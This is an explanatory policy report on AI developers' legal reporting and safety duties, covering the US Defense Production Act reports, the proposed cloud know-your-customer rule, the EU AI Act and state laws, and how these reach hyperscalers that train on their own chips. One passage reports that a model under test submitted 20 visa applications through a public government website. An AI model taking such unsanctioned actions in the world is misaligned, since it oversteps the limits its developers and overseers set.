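# AI developers' reporting and safety duties, and how far they reach hyperscalers that train on their own machines

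## What is a developer-side obligation, and how does it differ from a duty on the compute provider?

AI developers are the companies that train AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since 2023 the US government, the European Union and several US states have drawn up rules for the few developers that train the largest models. Most of these rules require developers to disclose information that outsiders would struggle to find out, such as whether a very large model is on the way or how the company tests it for dangerous abilities. The main regimes are a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under the Defense Production Act (a Korean War statute about industrial supply), the EU AI Act, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

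A developer-side obligation is a duty that falls on a company because it trains a model. Lawmakers could instead put a duty on the compute provider, the company that supplies the computers. When a start-up rents its machines, either duty can cover the same training run, and some researchers want both. Google trains models in its own data centers, so a developer-side obligation would still apply to it, but a duty triggered by supplying computers to a customer might not.

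### Training runs and compute thresholds

A model consists largely of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers pass huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Training runs use AI accelerators, which are chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of them at once.

One arithmetic step on such a chip is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point is the format computers use to store numbers with a decimal point. The total number of these operations in a run is its training compute, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The US measures use 10^26, ten times as much.

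Nvidia's H100, a leading accelerator in 2024, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of that because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 34% of full speed, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in that time would take about 38,000 chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the same assumptions about speed and duration but estimates around 60,000. Both estimates are high enough that a developer would not cross the threshold by accident.

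The thresholds count total floating-point operations (FLOP), not speed, so a slow group of computers can pass 10^26 if it runs for long enough. The two are easy to confuse because engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, wrongly describes the thresholds as operations per second.

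Lawmakers use training compute because a company can estimate it before training begins, and because the most capable models have tended to be those trained with the most compute. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts it as a workable proxy but wants definitions to include what a model can do as well. While definitions rest on compute, the choice of threshold greatly affects how many models they cover. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had crossed the EU threshold by June 2025, and that probably only a handful had crossed the American one.

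### Renting computers and owning them

Most AI companies rent their computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that a data center full of accelerators costs more than most developers can afford to build and maintain. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and customers run their own software on them. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service.

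The largest compute providers are the hyperscalers, companies that own and run very large data centers and sell cloud computing from them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the largest of them. Meta is a borderline case, sometimes classed as a "quasi-hyperscaler", because its data centers have a comparable global footprint but mainly serve its own applications.

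Hyperscalers also build their own models. Google, for example, owns its machines, while a start-up may rent from a provider at arm's length. Some developers fall in between because they rent from an investor, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place either at hyperscalers or in partnership with them, so developers without an independent supplier make up a good part of the industry that these laws address.

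### Where a law can attach the duty

The developer is the natural place to start because it knows the most about what it plans to train and on what data, which safety tests it ran, and what they found. But the authorities then depend on the developer's own account, and Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

A duty on the compute provider adds a source of information besides the developer. A cloud company already records which customer used how many chips and for how long, for billing. From those records and information about how the chips communicate, it can probably estimate a customer's total compute and tell whether the work looks like training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year. Heim and colleagues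 would go further and have the provider cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

Without access to a customer's code and data, a compute provider cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Customers can also spread a training run over several clouds so that no single provider sees all of it. Egan and Heim took their idea from banking, where a similar practice is called "structuring". When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split them into smaller ones. Both Egan and Heim and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* conclude that cloud companies would have to share information with one another.

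Legislators have mostly not imposed duties on compute providers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have bound both developers and the operators of computing clusters (large groups of chips with fast connections that let them work on one task). The California and New York laws that followed bind only developers. In Europe, according to CSIS, even the legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties for compute providers.

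### The rule that the US proposed for cloud companies

The main American attempt at a provider duty is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS published it on January 29, 2024 to carry out two presidential orders. One, from 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and move to new ones before anybody can trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also addressed the risk that a foreign customer might rent enough computing power to train a model that could help with such attacks.

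AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces a proposed rule that would require US cloud companies to check their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. Before opening an account, the company would collect the customer's name, address and means of payment, and identify who ultimately owns or controls the customer, including anyone with a stake of 25% or more. It would also verify those identities and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed.

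Under a separate provision on AI, a cloud company that knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks would have 15 days to report it to the Commerce Department. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the weights were protected against theft. BIS planned to define the technical conditions for such a model in later rules. An American company would also have to report buying a stake in a foreign developer if it paid partly in cloud credits and had reason to believe that the developer would use them to train such a model. Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

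None of this binds anyone today. The comment period ended in April 2024, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have completed or formally withdrawn it since. The department's latest measure on cloud access also depends on whom a data center serves, but it works through chip licenses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a license for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

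### When the supplier and the customer are the same company

Suppose the 2024 proposal had become law, and Google then trained a new model in its own data center. The proposal defined a customer as a person or company that contracts with a cloud provider for an account. Google does not sign a contract with itself, so there would be no customer to identify. There would be no foreign person to report either, because Google is an American company, and the proposal exempted accounts whose customer and owners were all US persons. Google could comply perfectly and the government would learn nothing about the model. (A subsidiary organized abroad, with its own contract for the parent's cloud, might have counted as a foreign customer. But the parent decides whether such a contract exists.)

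A developer duty still applies when a company trains on its own machines, because it does not depend on a sale. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes a proposal under the Defense Production Act that would have required any US company planning a large enough training run within the next six months to report the plan to BIS. The requirement would have applied whether the company rented the chips or owned them.

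Researchers noticed the gap in provider duties early on. Egan and Heim suggested broadening the term "compute provider" to cover in-house computing, so that large technology companies would keep records of their own use. Heim and colleagues likewise wrote that a developer should not escape these duties by labeling its use as internal. This would close the gap in the definition, but it would not restore an independent check on the developer, because Google's cloud division, for example, would be vouching for Google's AI division. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are one firm or close partners, and they recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

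A duty tied to the hardware would work somewhat better. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that governments require the registration of large clusters alongside any rules on models, and the 2023 order on AI included a similar reporting requirement. A hyperscaler would have to declare its cluster whether or not it had a tenant. The authorities would then know who can train a very large model, but they would still need the developer to tell them what it trains and how it tests the result.

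### The five regimes in December 2026

All five regimes place duties on developers, and none requires a cloud company to identify or report its customers. The Defense Production Act proposal would also have covered companies that build or acquire large clusters, but it is not in force. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that the federal government does not regulate frontier model development. The Illinois bill, which CSIS describes as recently approved in a comparison that runs to June 2026, adds duties for the outside evaluators who examine a developer's models.

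| Regime | Who is bound | Threshold | Main duty | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act reports (US) | Companies planning large training runs or clusters | 10^26 operations for training runs | Quarterly reports; answers to questions | BIS | Proposed 2024; not in force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify; assess and reduce risks | European Commission | In force |
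| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish safety framework; report incidents | Public; state authorities | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Publish safety framework; report incidents | Public; state authorities | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; outside evaluators | 10^26 operations | Safety framework; incident reports; outside evaluation | Public; state authorities | Approved by June 2026 |

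## What did the Defense Production Act reports require, and does any of it still apply?

No AI developer has to file these reports today. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent one mandatory survey in January 2024, proposed that September to make the reports quarterly, and never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. The Defense Production Act is still in force, including the government's power to demand information from companies, but as of December 5, 2026, that power is due to expire on December 11.

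The plan still matters for hyperscalers because it would have required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, whatever their use. The EU, California, New York and Illinois laws have no such requirement.

### The power to survey industry

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could steer industry toward war production. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the President put government contracts ahead of private ones. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including section 705, which was the legal basis for the AI reports.

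Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to the extent he considers necessary to carry out the Act. He can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), notes that this power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 had earlier delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

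BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off studies, in which it surveys a defense-relevant industry and writes a long assessment. Bullock, of the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI, notes that the bureau had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

A company that willfully refuses to answer commits a crime under section 705, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. The fine would be trivial for a company like Google, but the risk of prison or a court order is more serious. The one-year maximum sentence is still well short of the 20-year maximum in the proposed rule for cloud companies.

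### Two duties in one executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) required the Commerce Secretary to set up two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act.

One duty was for companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or had shown an intent to develop one. Under the order, such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data, for example by predicting the next word, without people labeling it first);
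- has at least tens of billions of parameters, which are mostly weights;
- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification.

One such task is helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a briefing by Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, explains that safety features did not take a model out of the definition. If the underlying model could help with a weapon, it still counted even if the chatbot refused.

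The other duty was for any individual or organization, of any kind, that acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster. They would have to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. A company that had never trained a model could therefore still have had to report.

Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named the start-up OpenAI and the hyperscalers Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose their training activities, security measures and safety test results.

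### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, without waiting for a new regulation, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the new requirement for the Associated Press in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

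Bullock writes that the survey collected information similar to what the later rule would have required, so it probably covered training plans, the security of model weights and safety tests. BIS does not appear to have published the answers or a list of the companies that responded. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google, for instance, reported a training run on its own machines, or whether anyone at BIS checked its answers.

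### The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024

The proposal of September 11, 2024 would have turned the one-off survey into a permanent system. It applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term that included both individuals and legal entities. A covered person would have had to report if it did either of two things, or planned to:

| | Training a model | Having a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Conducting a training run | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster |
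| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations in the run | More than 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second |
| Who would report | The developer, on rented or owned machines | The company with the cluster, whether or not it trained anything |

The cluster threshold, unlike the training threshold, was a speed. It applied to machines that were "transitively connected", which means that if one machine has a fast link to a second, and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. BIS counted the speed without "sparsity", a shortcut in which chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation, raising their advertised speed. About 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would reach the threshold.

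Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that BIS intended to cover these models in a separate survey.

Companies would have had to report every quarter on what they had done in the past quarter, what they planned for the next two, and where. If Microsoft had decided in February to begin a sufficiently large training run in June, its first-quarter report would have had to include the plan, so BIS could have known about the run before it began.

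BIS would then have sent the company questions, with 30 days to reply. If the answers were unclear, it could have sent more, with a deadline of seven days. According to Egan and colleagues at Skadden, the questions would have covered:

- current or planned training, development or production of dual-use foundation models;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team testing, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities;
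- other information about safety, reliability or national security.

This list was a minimum. Bullock stresses that BIS kept the right to ask about other things, which would have let it change its questions as models changed, without writing a new rule each time. Developers would have had to answer, unlike under the voluntary commitments that the leading companies had already made.

Under the proposal, a company that had reported once would have had to keep filing for as long as it met the conditions. Companies with no relevant activity would have had to affirm that every quarter, according to AGORA's 2024 entry on the proposal. Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only changes and additions. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to respond, because few had enough computing power to reach either threshold.

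### What the cluster reports would have added

If Amazon had finished a data center with 150,000 H100s and rented all of them to customers, it would have had to report the cluster even though it had no training run of its own. If Amazon had later moved its own researchers onto those machines, BIS would already have known the cluster's location and computing speed.

The same would have been true if Google had used a new cluster only to answer search queries. The threshold was based on a cluster's maximum capacity for training, so its owner could not avoid the duty by using it for something else. The definition also did not require a cluster to be in a single building, so two neighboring data centers with fast enough links could have counted as one cluster.

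BIS would still have depended on developers for information about their models. But if a company with a large cluster reported no training for several quarters, BIS could have asked what it was using the cluster for.

The two reports could also have served as a rough check on each other when a start-up rented its computers, because the start-up would have filed one and its supplier the other. Google would have filed both, but a false report would still have had to be consistent with a second report about buildings and hardware, which are harder to conceal than the purpose of a computation.

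Each duty had gaps. A company could have trained above 10^26 operations on a cluster too slow to be reportable, and would have owed only the training report. The proposal's cluster duty may also have been narrower than the executive order's. The order referred to anyone who "possesses" a cluster, while the proposal referred to "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the proposal's wording could have excluded a cluster that a hyperscaler had finished before the rule took effect, at least until the company expanded it. BIS would have needed to clarify this in a final rule, especially since it said elsewhere in the proposal that it wanted information from companies that already had the necessary hardware.

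### Objections to the reports

The main legal objection was that the Defense Production Act had nothing to do with AI safety. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment to BIS that the Act was an emergency statute and that the government should not use it outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar worry in 1992, when he said that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on the owners and workers of American businesses.

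Bullock thinks this is a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal one. Congress wrote section 705 very broadly and did not limit it to one-off studies or emergencies. Over the years, it has also expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" to cover homeland security, energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for more than weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking Chinese purchases of American chip companies.

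The text of section 705 supports this argument better than the gas and chip cases do. Those cases involved other powers in the Act, so they show that "national defense" is a broad term, but not that BIS can demand safety test results every quarter indefinitely. BIS tried to justify that demand by arguing that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software would need to build dual-use models into their products, so the government had to know whether those models were reliable and secure, and whether it should pay for more of them.

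That reasoning seems strongest for the clusters. Asking how much computing power American companies have, and where, is much like asking about industrial capacity, as older surveys did. Asking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen is further from the Act's original purpose, although it bears on homeland security. No court has ruled on either.

Bullock expected no lawsuit soon, because the developers would probably have had to bring it and none of them opposed mandatory reporting in principle. They did complain about the details. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times, and asked for longer deadlines for answers, changes to some definitions, and better protection for sensitive information. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it could use the answers.

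OpenAI had some reason to worry about how the government would use the reports. The proposal would have kept them confidential, and section 705 restricts their publication unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. But the government could still act on what it learned. Egan and colleagues at Skadden warned that BIS could use the reports to design new export controls or other restrictions on foreign access to models.

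Others thought the rule did too little. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, called for broader reporting on red-teaming and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware. Both would have given BIS a way to learn what a hyperscaler had left out of its own reports.

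### How the rule ended

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Bullock wrote that month that BIS would probably adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration dropped it. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office on January 20, 2025, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect these reports and any realistic chance that the proposed rule would be adopted. It did not repeal section 705 or Executive Order 13603, which the Congressional Research Service still described in August 2026 as a working basis for agencies to use the Act. A later President could therefore order a new survey of developers and cluster owners without waiting for Congress, if section 705 were in force at the time.

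### Whether section 705 is in force in December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It also reports that the Act lapsed in October 2025 and that Congress revived it in November. That renewal lasted until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended the Act to September 30.

The latest extension came in a stopgap spending law. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), dated August 2, changes the Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026. The President signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On October 8, after the old deadline, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150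 million for oil refineries under Title III of the Act.

Section 705, the survey power, is almost certainly in force on December 5, but it will lapse after December 11 without another extension. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections of the Act, and section 705 is not among them. A House bill would renew the expiring sections until September 2031.

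### Whether the government has used it on AI developers since

There is no public sign of another section 705 survey of AI developers since January 2024. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported in February that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act for a different purpose, to make Anthropic drop its limits on how customers could use its Claude models.

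That threat concerned Title I. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) distinguishes between two of the title's powers. The government routinely uses the first to have its orders, including those for software, filled ahead of others. The second, which is much more contentious, could let the President force a company to accept a contract or to allocate its services as he directs. Neither power requires a developer to report its training runs.

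The administration has mostly relied on cooperation to get information about models. *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* (Law360) describes an executive order under which developers may volunteer their models for government testing before release. In September 2026, the White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with the industry to regulating it.

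The administration's tone changed in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation and said it was not voluntary. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, found no mention of penalties or means of enforcement in the directive. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies.

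The charter the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that warns the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

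Section 705 is one power that could make these demands legally binding, but the coverage of them does not mention the Act. The demands are also much narrower than the 2024 proposal. A hyperscaler would have to report problems its models had caused, but it could still plan a training run or finish a new cluster without telling the federal government.

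## When must a developer notify the European Commission, and what follows?

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A hyperscaler that assigns its own chips to a large run will normally know this before training starts. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Unlike the American reports, these duties are in force. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

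### Which models the law presumes to carry systemic risk

The AI Act puts the most capable models in a special class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, with serious effects on the EU market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because abilities are difficult to compare, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise.

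The duty to notify applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that compute threshold is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and the guidelines give speech transcription and weather modeling as examples. Google could therefore train a model solely for weather with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duty to notify.

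The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the two weeks begin

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters more for a large company, which knows in advance that it will use 10^25 FLOP.

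The legislators reasoned in Recital 112 that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a developer can know before training ends whether its model will pass the threshold. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which legislators give their reasons. They help courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves.

Planning and allocation of compute come before the main training run, so under the Commission's guidelines the developer should estimate the total compute before starting that run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use during and after training. A company that had planned 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then decided to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training that counts toward the total would have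 two weeks from that decision to notify.

The Commission asks for slightly more than the Act does. Article 52 refers to what is "known", while the Commission's guidelines call for notice once a developer can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. A company could argue in court that a likely result is not yet known, but this would seldom help a hyperscaler with a flagship model, because a cluster that can reach the American threshold of 10^26 in 90 days passes the European one in nine days.

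### A run planned months ahead on the company's own chips

Suppose that on January 10 Google approves a new general-purpose model and sets aside 20,000 chips as fast as the H100, for 90 days from June 1. If the chips achieve 34% of their full speed, the run will use about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It will pass the EU threshold after 17 days. Three events could be said to start the clock:

| Event | Date | Notice due |
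|---|---|---|
| Google approves the plan and assigns the chips | January 10 | January 24 |
| Google completes its compute estimate just before training | May 31 | June 14 |
| The run passes 10^25 FLOP | About June 18 | About July 2 |

Google could not wait until the third event to notify the Commission, because by then it would have known the outcome for months. Choosing between the other two events is harder, but the January plan gives the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, which is enough for a rough estimate of the training compute. Article 52 and recital 112 therefore point to January, at least if the plan is firm.

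But the guidelines let a developer wait until just before the run starts to make its estimate, and the two weeks begin only then. Google could finish its estimate on May 31 and notify the Commission on June 14, two weeks into training. The Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following the Commission's own guidelines.

A start-up renting the same 20,000 chips would have a signed contract with its cloud provider, showing the date, quantity and rental period. Google's allocation would be an internal decision that it could change at any time, and it might later describe the January plan as provisional. The evidence for or against that description would be in Google's own planning documents.

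In another respect, a developer that owns its machines has less excuse for notifying the Commission late than one that rents them, because it knows which chips it has, how well they perform and which other projects need them.

### What the developer has to tell the Commission

The notice can be short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives an email address for notifications at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules.

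Under the guidelines, a developer does not have to report the data center's location, the chips' owner or the run's dates, though it may reveal some of this if it bases its estimate on the hardware. BIS would still have collected much more information under its proposal, and would have done so every quarter.

The developer also supplies the compute figure itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. A cloud provider's records could help verify a start-up's claims, but not Google's, because Google trains on its own machines.

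### Arguing that a model is an exception

When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. Most such arguments would have to show that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data.

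The Commission does not accept safety measures as a valid argument because, in its view, the risk remains and the developer has to keep managing it. Safety measures also made no difference under the American definition of a dual-use foundation model.

These arguments may become easier to win because "high-impact" is a relative standard. The Commission does not tie the term to a fixed level of ability, and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the best models as they improve. The Commission also says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A hyperscaler with one flagship and several smaller models might reasonably seek an exception for the smaller ones.

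Sending arguments does not suspend the developer's duties. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class once the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

### When the Commission acts without a notice

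The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class by designating it, if it finds that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The duties for a designated model begin when the developer learns of the designation. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

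The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it but did not. The duties then apply from when the model first met the condition, and the Commission may fine the developer.

Whether a developer gains anything in practice by not notifying the Commission depends on whether the Commission finds out. If a hyperscaler trains a model in its own data center and doesn't tell the Commission, the Commission may have little besides rumors and whistleblowers to go on before the model is released.

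### Who counts as the developer in EU law

The Act's word for the developer is "provider". Article 3(3) defines it as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Payment makes no difference, and neither does the ownership of the computers. The cases below apply examples from the Commission's guidelines to companies that own their machines and companies that do not:

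| How the model comes about | Owner of the computers | Developer in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains a model and sells it | Google | Google |
| A start-up trains a model on Google's cloud and sells it | Google | The start-up |
| A contractor trains a model for Microsoft, which sells it as its own | The contractor | Microsoft |
| A start-up trains a model and uploads it to a Microsoft website for downloads | The start-up | The start-up |

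Google owns the machines in the first two cases but has to notify only in the first. A hyperscaler can become the developer of a model it did not train. If a start-up clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU market, and Amazon builds that model into a product it sells there, the Commission would treat Amazon as the developer. A company that modifies another's model heavily enough can also become the developer.

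Article 2 of the amended AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established, so the location of its data centers does not matter (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A developer established outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. Models that a company never places on the market raise a separate problem, because the definition depends on market placement.

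### What a developer of a systemic-risk model must do

Article 55 contains the main duties. Summaries such as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reduce them to a few items:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- protect the model against theft and misuse.

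The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists the relevant risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the main training run, and it expects the developer to assess and reduce risks from then on. It treats later training by the same company as part of the same model's life. In the earlier example, Google's duties for its new model would run through the 90 days of training, its release and any later updates.

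Incident reporting has already led the Commission to ask developers for more detail. In November 2026, according to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

Owning the hardware makes a difference only to the cybersecurity duty. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces this part of the Act, shows that the developer must protect the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. A start-up on rented machines must get much of that protection from its supplier. Google controls the buildings, the chips and the staff with access to them, so it can meet the duty directly and cannot blame a supplier if it fails.

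### Documentation of compute and energy

Under Article 53, developers of all general-purpose models must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and give information to companies that build products on the model. They must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

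Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the energy consumption. A developer that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the evaluations and any adversarial testing.

A hyperscaler should be able to measure the energy, since it runs the data center and pays for its electricity, but a tenant may have to ask the operator for the figure. The figure could also help an official test the compute estimate. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 running at full power for 90 days would use roughly 30 gigawatt-hours, before cooling. If Google reported 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP on such chips and a tenth of that energy, at least one of its figures would probably be wrong. Both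 figures would still come from Google, and the AI Office would have to request the documentation to see them.

### The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. Independent experts supplied more in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs up to it writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and manage the risks, and gives the AI Office a report on each model.

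The chapter also covers the company's internal organization. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, under which the developer must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power could matter a good deal at a hyperscaler, where they will compete for chips with the teams that train the models and with paying cloud customers.

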